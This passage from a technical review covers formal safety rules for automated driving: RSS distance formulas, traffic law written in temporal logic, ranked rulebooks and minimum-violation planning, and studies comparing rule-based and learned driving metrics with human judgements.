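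*SafeCast* (2025), which describes a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, estimates acceleration and braking limits from each vehicle's recent movements instead of using one fixed set. It fixes the response time at 0.8 s on motorways, which gives a safe distance of 55 m with the other values from the first example. Estimating the limits this way makes the predictions more realistic, but it is a risky basis for a guarantee. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so a few seconds of ordinary driving reveal little about b_f.

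### The IEEE 2846 standard

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users (IEEE, 2022). Developers must consider these assumptions when they build a safety model, whether it is RSS or another model.

IEEE 2846 does not supply the regulated values that the 2017 paper called for, so two developers can both follow it and build cars that keep very different distances. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to decide which assumptions apply in a scene and to find suitable values or ranges for them. IEEE's working group also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. Both versions of the standard exclude perception and prediction errors from their scope, and the group says that neither guarantees the safety of the whole system.

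### Adapting the parameters on the road

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or steep road with ice. Each region has its own limits on braking and friction, and engineers can prove a safe distance for it. The vehicle switches between regions as conditions change, and can switch before it has direct evidence of a change, for example when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof holds as long as the vehicle has chosen the right region.

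Newer work changes the parameters while the vehicle drives. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider a car that can leave its trajectory planning to a remote server. This saves computing power and energy in the car, but sending the data lengthens the response time. They add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, in which the distance is too short for the remote planner but long enough to switch back to the car's own. In the first example, a car 50 m behind another is in this state if the response takes 1 s remotely and 0.5 s locally, including the switch. The car may keep using the server but must prepare to take over. They tested the method in simulation and on a real vehicle.

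*ScenePilot* (2026) adapts the RSS formulas for testing. RSS distances are deliberately conservative, so many situations that violate them are still easy to escape. *ScenePilot* replaces them with distances based on physical limits to generate scenes in which the driving policy fails to avoid an avoidable collision.

VLM-CASE adapts to weather and road surface. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, labels the road surface in the front camera's image as dry, wet or snowy. It also labels the weather, time of day and lighting. The system converts the surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, which limits the braking in the RSS formula, and adds extra distance when visibility is poor. A single limit covers braking and steering together, so the car slows before a snowy curve.

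Yang, Li and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator with a lead car that braked hard to a stop. It succeeded in all 54 runs. The same controller with parameters fixed for a dry road in clear daylight succeeded in 81.5% of runs overall and in 50% on snow. When it failed, the car usually had enough distance to stop, but it left its lane because it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed. The results therefore support adapting to friction in general more than adapting the RSS distance in particular.

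The guarantee now also depends on the labels being right. Before extra training, the vision-language model got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images. Training on 8,448 simulated images raised that to 98.3%, but the test images came from the same simulator. On a real road, a model that mistook snow for a wet surface would double the grip the car assumes.

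## Traffic law in temporal logic, and rulebooks that rank the rules

Traffic law covers matters that RSS leaves out, such as solid lines and red lights at empty junctions, but legislators write it in ordinary language, which drivers, police and courts must interpret. A planner needs rules it can evaluate computationally, so many researchers write traffic laws in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must be true at which times.

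### "Always", "eventually" and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its formulas from comparisons such as "speed is at most 13.9 m/s". The words "and", "or", "not" and "if" join these comparisons, and two operators add time:

- G[a,b] φ, or "always φ", is true if φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- F[a,b] φ, or "eventually φ", is true if φ holds at one or more moments in that period.

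As Sogokon and colleagues explain, an "always" formula suits a requirement such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle, and an "eventually" formula suits reaching a target within a set time.

A trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it. Robustness is a number that adds by how much: it is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. We calculate it from the innermost comparison outwards:

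| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| v ≤ c | c − v |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value during the period |
| eventually φ | the largest value during the period |

Take a stop sign as an example. Let v be the car's speed in m/s and d the distance in metres from its front bumper to the stop line, positive before the line. Suppose a ten-second recording covers the approach and the crossing, and the car must stop within the last two metres. The formula is

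F[0,10] (v ≤ 0.01 and d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 2)

The speed threshold is 0.01 instead of zero to allow for measurement error. At each moment, the robustness of the part in brackets is the smallest of 0.01 − v, d and 2 − d. The robustness of the whole formula is the largest of these values over the ten seconds. The table shows the moment with the largest value in each of two invented recordings.

| Recording | Speed | Distance to line | 0.01 − v | Robustness |
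|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0 m/s | 1 m | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rolling stop | 2 m/s | 1 m | −1.99 | −1.99 |

The rolling stop fails by a wide margin, but the full stop passes by only 0.01, because a car's speed cannot fall below zero. A small positive robustness therefore doesn't always mean the car nearly broke the rule. The calculation also compares metres with metres per second, so stopping a metre out of place counts as much as driving 1 m/s too fast unless the engineer rescales the two quantities. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a car that exceeds the speed limit by 1 m/s for a second has the same robustness as one that does so for an hour.

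The formula is also too simple for everyday use, because a car that never reaches a stop line would violate it. A better version requires that whenever the car is crossing the line, it stood still in the two metres before the line at some moment in the previous ten seconds. Requiring a two-second stop, as McKelvie's 1986 field study did, means putting an "always" operator inside an "eventually" operator, so that at some moment the car is at a standstill and remains so for the next two seconds.

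### From legal text to formula

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the translation of a law into two tasks. Codification turns the structure of a sentence into logic, and concretisation gives its words a measurable meaning. They consider concretisation the harder task. Their example is the German law on overtaking:

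| What the law requires | Formula |
|---|---|
| A driver moving left to overtake must not endanger anyone behind | G (starting to overtake → safe distance to the rear) |
| The driver must return to the right as soon as possible | G (merging back ↔ safe to return) |
| The driver must not obstruct the road user they have overtaken | G (finishing overtaking → safe distance to the rear) |

The researchers, who included legal scholars, used court decisions and commentaries to translate "endanger" and "obstruct" into the same measurable condition. An overtaking driver may make a following driver slow down, as long as the following driver can do so safely. German law sets no fixed distance for returning to the right lane, but the vehicle behind must be able to stop if the one in front brakes in an emergency.

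In the formula, "as soon as possible" means the moment when the gap is large enough. Read literally, the two-way arrow requires a car passing a row of lorries to pull in at every gap that is large enough, which many drivers would find pointless.

Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that their software for detecting overtaking and measuring safe distances matches its definitions. Whether those definitions capture what the law means remains a legal judgement. In an earlier paper, *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff argue that the effort might be worthwhile for manufacturers because nobody can hold a vehicle responsible for a collision if it provably obeys the rules at all times.

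*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) covers German motorway driving more broadly. It combines the national code with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing any logic, Maierhofer and colleagues restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. For example, the rule on following distance requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle cut in during the last three seconds.

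Many of the numbers in the formulas came from the researchers. Abrupt braking means decelerating at more than 2 m/s². A car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in the lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. When a car passes slow traffic on the right, a "slightly higher" speed means less than 20 km/h faster.

They tested eight rules on several seconds of recorded driving from each of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 95% of the vehicles avoided unnecessary braking, 78% kept to the speed limits and 63% kept a safe distance. Only 37% obeyed all eight rules. The safe-distance rule was lenient because its formula assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s and that both cars could brake almost equally hard. Two cars at 30 m/s needed only 11 m between them, although a car at 35 m/s closing on one at 25 m/s needed 42 m. Every vehicle obeyed three of the rules because the situations in which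 drivers might break them never arose, so those results show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

A planner that obeyed all these rules would therefore drive differently from most human drivers around it. The motorway rules also exclude junctions. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers them and separately treats junctions that have traffic lights, signs or neither.

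### The UK Highway Code

In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* reported that no one had published a comprehensive formal set of traffic rules. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, covered more rules by using simpler logic. They analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They left out rules that make no sense for an automated car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility.

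Each Prolog rule matches a situation and the car's intentions to a list of actions. An action marked "must" has legal force, while one marked "should" is advice. A car that leaves its fog lights on after the fog clears receives four "must" actions: turn off the fog lights, be considerate, drive with care and attention, and do not drive dangerously. A planner can directly carry out only the instruction about the lights. Collenette and colleagues left it to others to define "considerate".

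In a simple simulation, the researchers compared a car that followed all the advice with one that followed only the "must" rules. The second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They judged its driving strictly legal but said it would fail a driving test. The simulation covered only three scenarios on a grid, but it shows why formalising only the binding rules would produce poor driving. The code requires drivers to be considerate without defining what that means, and the specific "should" rules supply part of the definition.

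### Translation by language models

Language models can do some of this translation. *TR2MTL* (2024) used them to turn traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL that Maierhofer and colleagues also use. GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted to reason step by step, was the most accurate. Across all the models, most of the wrong translations came from longer sentences, which is a serious weakness for legal work because exceptions make sentences longer. The researchers also checked translations by hand, which remains important because a formula can be grammatically correct and still have the wrong meaning.

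Current models are much stronger and probably make fewer such errors. Work on the method also continues, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog in four stages. But better translation helps mainly with codification. When a rule requires a "safe distance" without defining it, someone still has to choose the distance.

### What resists translation

Some of the vagueness in traffic law is useful. Maierhofer and colleagues note that courts have to decide cases with incomplete evidence, so legislators avoid precise thresholds that nobody could check afterwards. They argue that automated vehicles can follow precise rules because they record the traffic around them. Those recordings address the problem of evidence, but a word like "reasonable" also lets the law follow changing social norms, while a formula fixes one interpretation until somebody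 rewrites it. Sogokon and colleagues point out that in a driving test, the examiner both interprets the rules and watches for violations.

"When safe" is hard to express in a formula because it depends on what happens next. In the van scene, CROSS spends 4 seconds over the line while the oncoming lane is clear for 90 m. In that time the automated vehicle covers 32 m at 8 m/s, and an oncoming car at 14 m/s covers 56 m. If that car appears just as the manoeuvre begins and does not slow down, the two are 2 m apart when the automated vehicle gets back into its lane. With oncoming traffic at 25 m/s, the same manoeuvre needs at least 132 m. A rule that defines "clear" as 90 m is therefore barely adequate at the lower speed and dangerous at the higher one, so the formula has to include speeds and a prediction of what oncoming traffic will do.

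Some traffic rules contain their own exceptions. The German rule against driving faster than traffic in the lane to the left has three, for slow-moving queues, broad lane markings and access ramps. Other exceptions arise when one instruction overrides another. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy in the Highway Code, in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and all of these override everyday rules. Their program does not include this hierarchy or check whether the actions it returns conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) suggests running formalised rules in parallel to find such conflicts.

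Rules also vary from place to place. Lippert, Glatzki and Winner (2022), in *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving*, put much of this variation into the map. Each section of lane has its own entries for speed, priority and overtaking, and each of its boundaries is labeled to show whether crossing is allowed, conditional, prohibited or physically impossible. The planner can then use the same general formula everywhere, but it depends on the map being correct and up to date.

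### How a rulebook compares trajectories

Even well-translated rules can conflict, so the planner needs a way to choose which one to break. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes work on Queensland's overtaking rules that handles exceptions and conflicts by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed this idea into a general method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

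In a rulebook, a rule is a function that assigns each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car's own trajectory.

The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. If the speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that is already speeding cannot lower its score by slowing down. It can if the rule measures the time spent over the limit, and multiplying that time by the largest excess speed also discourages going far over the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that the car brakes even when it cannot avoid the impact.

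The rulebook also contains a pre-order, which is a ranking that may be incomplete. One rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or their relative rank can be left open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

If the rules are ranked from first to last with no ties, the planner compares possible plans much as alphabetical order compares words. It compares their violations of the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if those are equal.

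In the van scene, suppose that clearance to people ranks above the solid line, and the line ranks above progress. The clearance rule requires one metre, and the violations over a five-second plan are:

| Rule, highest first | WAIT | CROSS | SQUEEZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance: metres short | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Solid line: metres over | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Progress: seconds lost | 5 | 0 | 0 |

SQUEEZE comes last because it is the only trajectory that violates the top rule. WAIT ranks above CROSS because it stays behind the line, so the order is WAIT, CROSS, SQUEEZE. The order would be the same if the delay were 5 hours instead of 5 seconds, so the car waits for as long as the van stands there.

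Suppose that clearance still ranks highest, but the rulebook does not say whether the line or progress matters more. WAIT and CROSS both still beat SQUEEZE, but neither beats the other. Censi and colleagues regard such incomparable outcomes as an advantage, because a regulator can rule out SQUEEZE and leave the rest to manufacturers. However, the car must still either wait or cross, and the people in the street care about which it does. Developers at nuTonomy added priorities until the order was complete.

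Three operations refine a rulebook without reversing any strict preference between outcomes that it already contains:

- **Priority refinement** adds a ranking between two rules, such as placing the line above progress.
- **Aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their violations with positive weights.
- **Augmentation** adds a new rule below all the others.

A country could therefore publish a short rulebook, and a city or manufacturer could complete it without contradicting it. But aggregation brings back the problem of choosing weights. In one of the paper's experiments, a car had to change lanes near a junction, and its path depended on the weight given to smooth turning. With augmentation, engineers have to recheck their earlier decisions, because a new safety rule usually belongs near the top of the ranking, where it can overturn existing preferences.

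### Minimum-violation planning

A rulebook only ranks outcomes, so the car also needs a way to find the best one it can achieve. This search is called minimum-violation planning. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that accounts for how a real car steers and brakes. It requires a complete ranking of the rules, although several rules may share a priority class.

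This method compares two trajectories by the most important rule each one violates. It prefers the trajectory for which that rule ranks lower. If the two rules are in the same class, it prefers the trajectory with the smaller violation. If the violations are also equal, it does not go on to compare lower-ranked rules, as a rulebook would.

The algorithm works upwards from the least important rules:

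1. Look for a trajectory that satisfies every rule.
2. If there is none, relax the lowest class. The planner may now violate those rules, but it keeps the violations small and must still satisfy all the others.
3. If that fails, relax the next class up, first by itself and then together with the lowest, and continue up the ranking in this way.
4. Stop at the first combination that allows a trajectory.

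At each time step, the planner solves a small optimisation problem for steering and acceleration, usually in less than a hundredth of a second. Mathematical conditions called control barrier functions limit these choices to keep the car from breaking any rule it still has to satisfy. N classes of rules give 2ᴺ combinations, or 4,096 for twelve classes, but the search usually needs to try only the first few.

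Xiao and colleagues tested eight rules in three simulated scenes. Clearance to pedestrians had the highest priority, and minimum speed had the lowest, just below lane keeping. In one scene, the car could not keep its distance from a moving vehicle and a parked one without driving below the minimum speed. The planner relaxed only the speed rule and produced a trajectory with a violation score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1.

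In a scene much like the one with the van, a pedestrian had just got out of a vehicle parked in the road. The planner stopped behind the vehicle. Stopping broke only the minimum-speed rule, so it was the best result under the ranking. The researchers commented that this might not be desirable. When they relaxed lane keeping as well, the car drove past with a lane violation of 0.058. The algorithm had worked correctly, but the ranking was at fault because it placed the trajectory they preferred below the one the algorithm had found.

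### Two ways to get past the van

One fix is to rank progress above the solid-line rule. CROSS then beats WAIT, and SQUEEZE remains last. But then any delay, however short, justifies crossing a solid line by any distance, as long as the car keeps clear of other road users. It might cross to pass a queue at a red light, or to save one second by passing a slightly slower car.

A threshold makes this repair less drastic. If the progress rule counts only delay beyond 60 seconds, the car waits for a minute and then crosses, like the driver behind the broken-down car who waits a reasonable time. The engineer has to choose how long a wait is reasonable, and the planner has to track how long the car has waited. If the planner restarted the count with each five-second plan, it would never reach the threshold.

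The other repair is to write in an exception from the law. On British roads with double white lines, rule 129 of the Highway Code applies when the line nearest the driver is solid. The bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, from Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, gives its wording. Drivers must not cross or straddle the line, except to enter premises or a side road when it is safe. They may also cross if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle. The same applies to overtaking a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. As a formula, with 10 mph rounded to 4.5 m/s, this is roughly

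G (over the line → (safe and entering premises or a side road) or (necessary and clear and (passing a stationary vehicle or passing a listed road user at ≤ 4.5 m/s)))

CROSS now has a line violation of zero while the road is clear. WAIT and CROSS tie on the top two rules, so the car chooses the one that makes more progress, which is CROSS. If a lorry is approaching, the exception doesn't apply and the car waits.

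Where the law contains a suitable exception, this is the better repair, because it leaves the line's priority unchanged everywhere else. The exception still has to be made precise. A car waiting at a red light is also a stationary vehicle, so the definition of "necessary" has to distinguish a queue from a delivery van. The exception also applies only to the obstacles it names. Rule 129 does not cover fallen trees, so a planner that followed the formula literally would wait behind one indefinitely. A delay threshold is a useful fallback for unlisted obstacles. In a country whose law has no exception for stationary vehicles, a threshold may be the only way to get past the van, and the car would then be breaking the law.

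### Tiny violations at the top

Under a complete ranking, no gain on lower-ranked rules can make up for violating a higher-ranked one, however small the violation. In the van scene, passing the person at 0.99 m instead of the required 1 m would count as worse than waiting for an hour.

Xiao and colleagues encountered this when they used their planner to grade trajectories. A trajectory failed if the planner could find a better one. One candidate came slightly too close to a moving vehicle (a violation of 0.01) and had a lane violation of 0.025. The planner's alternative kept its distance, but had a lane violation of 0.028 and a minimum-speed violation of 0.742. The candidate failed, although a passenger might well have preferred it. The researchers warn that the method could fail too many trajectories in practice, and suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

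Ignoring small differences seems an obvious remedy, but it can leave the planner with no best choice. Suppose it ignores differences of less than 5 cm in clearance and lets the line decide between such trajectories:

| Trajectory | Short of the required clearance | Over the line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 30 cm |
| B | 4 cm | 20 cm |
| C | 8 cm | 10 cm |

B beats A and C beats B because the clearances in each pair are close enough to count as equal, so the ranking depends on the line. But A beats C because their clearances differ by 8 cm. Rounding each violation down to a multiple of 5 cm removes the cycle, although a difference of a millimetre can then change the ranking when a violation is close to the next multiple.

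The problem is worse when the outcome is uncertain. If the top rule measures the probability of a collision, even a one-in-a-billion difference outweighs all the rules below it. Driving almost always carries more risk than staying parked, so the car might never leave. The hand-weighted rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, by contrast, tolerated too much risk. To avoid both problems, a rulebook's designer has to decide how small a risk to treat as zero.

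### The work of ranking

In 2019 nuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including some for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals. Ranking 200 rules would involve 19,900 pairs. They proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups instead. Twelve groups form only 66 pairs, but rules within a group still need their own ranking or weights.

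The number of decisions is manageable, but some are too important to leave to engineers. In an experiment with nuTonomy's test car, the planner was given false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 m ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the oncoming lane, making a collision unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and so a slower impact. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding others, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact would be faster.

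Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should settle such priorities after public discussion. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other rule groups as open to debate. Researchers can use logic to work out what an order implies, but they have to ask people whether they agree with it.

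## How closely each approach matches human judgement

The Reasonable Crowd dataset, released in 2021, lets researchers compare a ranking of rules with people's judgements of driving. It contains 92 simulated traffic situations and 576 ways of driving through them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, watched two videos of a car driving through the same situation and chose the one that showed more reasonable driving. Sixty-five workers gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs of videos, about 24 per pair. All of them reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs.

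Annotators often disagreed. In 763 pairs, more than 90% of them chose the same video, but in 180 pairs the split was 60–40 or closer. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers scored the trajectories, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was treated as the right choice. The median annotator agreed with these choices 84% of the time.

### Ranking the rules or fitting their weights

The comparison used 14 hand-written rules, each with a measure of violation, and several ways of combining them. For the rulebook, experts who had not seen the data ranked the rules, putting collisions with people first. Their ranking left 118 pairs undecided, so a small decision tree fitted to the data was used for those. The learned models received the same 14 violation scores but learned from the answers how to combine them. Logistic regression gives each score a fixed weight, much like a hand-weighted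 reward, but the weights are fitted to the answers. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so the effect of one violation can depend on the others.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a new rulebook on the same pairs. They sorted 19 rules into five groups, ranked from highest to lowest priority: immediate safety, keeping to the road and the correct side, clearance and similar rules, predictability, and precautions. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because the dataset was unsuitable for testing them.

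| Method | What the answers were used to fit | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | the whole model | 82.3% |
| Chang and colleagues, tuned | thresholds within rules | 81.8% |
| Chang and colleagues, untuned | nothing | 80.9% |
| Logistic regression | the weights | 79.1% |
| 2021 rulebook with decision tree | undecided pairs | 78.4% |

Results for each method varied by about 2 or 3 percentage points between test runs, so no method in the table is clearly best. A ranking not fitted to the data did about as well as models trained on it. However, some of the newer rules came from the 2021 work, which had already reported where its own rulebook went wrong.

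The comparison is also a limited test of rules against learning, because the learned models' only inputs were the hand-written violation scores. They could not account for anything the rules did not measure. Neither rulebook included progress in the test, so the results do not show whether people would rather wait behind the van or cross the line. The videos covered only sunny weather on two maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users did not react to the car.

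Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. But a model could score above 84%. If 84 of every 100 people chose the same video in every pair, the average person would agree with the majority 84% of the time, while a model that always picked the majority's choice would score 100%.

Some of the disagreement comes from the rules, as the clearest pairs show. Where more than 90% of people chose the same video, the random forest agreed with them 93.3% of the time and the 2021 rulebook 86.8%, so the rulebook was wrong about twice as often. The newer rulebook may do better on these pairs.

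Some of these errors have identifiable causes. In one pair, a car either passed very close to a vehicle on its right or went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators chose the second option, but the rulebook ranked it lower because even a slight violation of the higher-priority correct-side rule outweighed the close pass. In another pair, the rulebook ranked changing lanes higher because it kept the car further from a pedestrian who was off the road. All 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane, which suggests that the required clearance was too large. The answers also showed that the rulebook lacked a rule about giving way to people on a crossing.

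### Reordering and rewording the rules

Chang and colleagues also looked for the best ranking in each of the 92 situations. They kept immediate safety at the top and reordered the other four groups, which raised agreement from 81.0% to 86.0%. In one situation, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default ranking favoured changing lanes to keep clear of them, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the close approach, which a rule that measures only distance does not take into account.

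The example is convincing, but the 86% is not a fair estimate of how well such rankings would work in new situations, because the researchers chose each ranking using the same answers they scored it on. Four groups have 24 possible orders, and each situation has only about 18 pairs, so picking the best order would produce some improvement by chance. The improvement was 84 pairs, or fewer than one per situation.

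The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. The original correct-side rule requires the car's whole outline to stay on the correct side of the road. Chang and colleagues tried a version that checks only the car's centre point. This version changed the preferred trajectory in 69 of the 1,682 pairs and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%. It also changed which rule decided the comparison in 171 pairs.

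In the van scene, CROSS goes 0.8 m over the line. If the vehicle is 1.9 m wide, its centre stays on the correct side by 15 cm. CROSS therefore breaks the original rule but satisfies the reworded one, even though both versions would have the same name and rank.

Another change to the rules on clearance to other vehicles used the direction the car is facing, instead of its future path, to decide whether a vehicle is in front or to one side. This changed only 23 preferences and raised agreement slightly, to 81.6%, but it changed the deciding rule in 251 pairs. Two rulebooks can therefore agree with people about equally often while giving different explanations for the same choices.

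### Does EPDMS agree with people in hard scenes?

EPDMS, the NAVSIM score that multiplies its most serious terms and averages the rest, has had less favourable results. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) first scored the trained drivers whose journeys make up NAVSIM, who averaged 0.90 on the test scenes. They lost points mainly for progress and for lane keeping, which a driver fails by staying more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds. Many of the low scores came from sensible driving, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle.

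The researchers then built 5,730 pairs around these two terms, each containing the recorded human trajectory and an alternative from a fixed list. In some pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the rest, the two differ only in progress, and the human is slower. On the 1,166 test pairs, EPDMS matched the human label 41.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

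The way the researchers chose the pairs explains much of this result. When two trajectories differ only in progress, EPDMS always gives the faster one a higher score. The annotator preferred the slower human trajectory in 304 of 503 such pairs, so EPDMS was bound to be wrong in all 304. For pairs that trade lane keeping against progress, the EPDMS weights give

score of faster − score of lane-keeper = (5 × progress gap − 2) / 16

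The faster trajectory wins only if its progress score is more than 0.4 higher than that of the lane-keeping trajectory. The researchers required a gap of only 0.2, so they included many pairs in which the lane-keeping trajectory wins.

The official score's filter, which excuses a violation that the human driver also committed, would change some of these results. Song and colleagues evidently did not use this filter, since the human drivers lost points for lane keeping, which it would have excused. If the human left the lane and made more progress, the filter would cancel the penalty and rank the human first, as the annotator usually did. It would not help with the pairs that differ only in progress.

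DriveCritic is a vision-language model trained to choose between two trajectories. It receives camera images, a map showing both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the two disputed EPDMS terms. Its choice matched the human label on 76.0% of test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without extra training. Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed DriveCritic's choice in 18% of pairs.

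DriveCritic's 76% score is weaker evidence than it seems. The annotator preferred the recorded human trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, so always picking that trajectory would score 78.2%. DriveCritic is not told which trajectory is the human's, but its training encouraged identifying it, because the researchers assumed that the human trajectory was better in 2,626 of the 4,564 training pairs. GPT-5 labelled the others. The paper's main author labelled all the test pairs alone, and the researchers did not measure whether other people would agree. These labels are much less representative than the 24 answers per pair in Reasonable Crowd.

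### DriveJudge: deciding which rules apply

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, keep the written rules but let a vision-language model switch some of them off. The model sees four frames from a front camera, each beside a drawing of the scene from above, with the planned trajectory marked. For each of seven EPDMS rules, it answers whether the rule is useful in this scene. It does not judge whether the car broke the rule, because ordinary code measures that more precisely. The score is

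Π (gₘ sₘ + 1 − gₘ) × Σ gₘ wₘ sₘ / Σ gₘ wₘ

Here sₘ is the score on rule m, wₘ is its weight, and gₘ is 1 if the rule is on and 0 if it is off. The product covers collisions, the drivable area and driving direction, and the average covers the other four rules. A rule that is off contributes a factor of 1 to the product and drops out of the average.

In the van scene, the model might switch off the lane-keeping and driving-direction rules. CROSS then loses no points for crossing the line and can score 1. SQUEEZE can still score 1, as it can under EPDMS, because DriveJudge can switch off a rule when breaking it is sensible but can't add a missing one.

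To train the model, the researchers collected 33,577 two-second clips of human driving and had people label whether the driving was reasonable in context. If people approved of a clip but a rule scored it low, the researchers marked that rule in the training data as one to switch off. Otherwise the rule stayed on.

They tested the result on 1,083 clips and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half. Ranking clips at random gives an AUC of 50%, and ranking them perfectly gives 100%.

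| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scoring clips directly | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring clips directly | 56.6% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% |
| Vision-language model trained to score clips directly | 68.7% |
| DriveJudge, smaller model | 78.0% |
| DriveJudge, larger model | 78.9% |

The models in the fourth and fifth rows both learned from the human labels, but the one that used the written rules did 9 percentage points better. According to the researchers, this is because vision-language models can interpret the situation but are inaccurate about exact positions. In one clip, the model that scored directly missed a car leaving its lane during a left turn, while the lane-keeping code detected it.

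People judged 76.7% of the test clips reasonable, so approving every clip would be that accurate. The larger DriveJudge model did modestly better, with an accuracy of 81% to 84%, depending on the score required to count a clip as reasonable. EPDMS had an accuracy of 44% to 67%.

### What the choice of scenes does to the result

Sun and colleagues searched more than 300,000 recordings for moments when human driving scored badly under the rules, and labelled only those. This is a sensible way to find scenes where context matters, but the error rate in those scenes exaggerates how often the rules are wrong overall. For example, if the rules gave low scores to 100 of 1,000 clips and people found the driving reasonable in 85 of those 100, incorrect low scores would make up 85% of the selected clips but only 8.5% of all clips.

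The selection would also exclude clips in which the rules gave bad driving a high score, such as one where the driver squeezed past a pedestrian. The 57.7% figure therefore applies to EPDMS only on scenes where human drivers scored badly, and is not an estimate of how it performs in ordinary traffic.

On NAVSIM's standard test scenes, the two measures differ much less in how they rank planners. Sun and colleagues tested eight planners, which scored 0.818 to 0.865 on EPDMS and 0.882 to 0.924 on DriveJudge. The rankings were the same except that the third and fourth planners swapped places. EPDMS may therefore be good enough for ranking planners on these scenes, even though it misjudges many individual manoeuvres.

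The researchers also tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, after removing 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as ambiguous. On the remaining 862, DriveJudge agreed with the label 82.8% of the time, DriveCritic 76.3% and EPDMS 56.5%. A simple measure of distance from the recorded drive, which always picks the human trajectory, agreed on 608 pairs, or 70.5%. The annotator had originally preferred the human trajectory in 912 pairs, which is 304 more, so unless some labels changed, the annotator had sided with the human in every removed pair.

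That number also matches the 304 pairs in which the annotator preferred the human trajectory and it differed only in being slower. If those are the pairs the researchers removed, the faster trajectory is the right answer in every remaining pair that differs only in progress. Giving progress too much weight would then no longer lower a measure's score, which may be why EPDMS did so much better on the reduced set than on the full set.

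### Agreement, safety and the law

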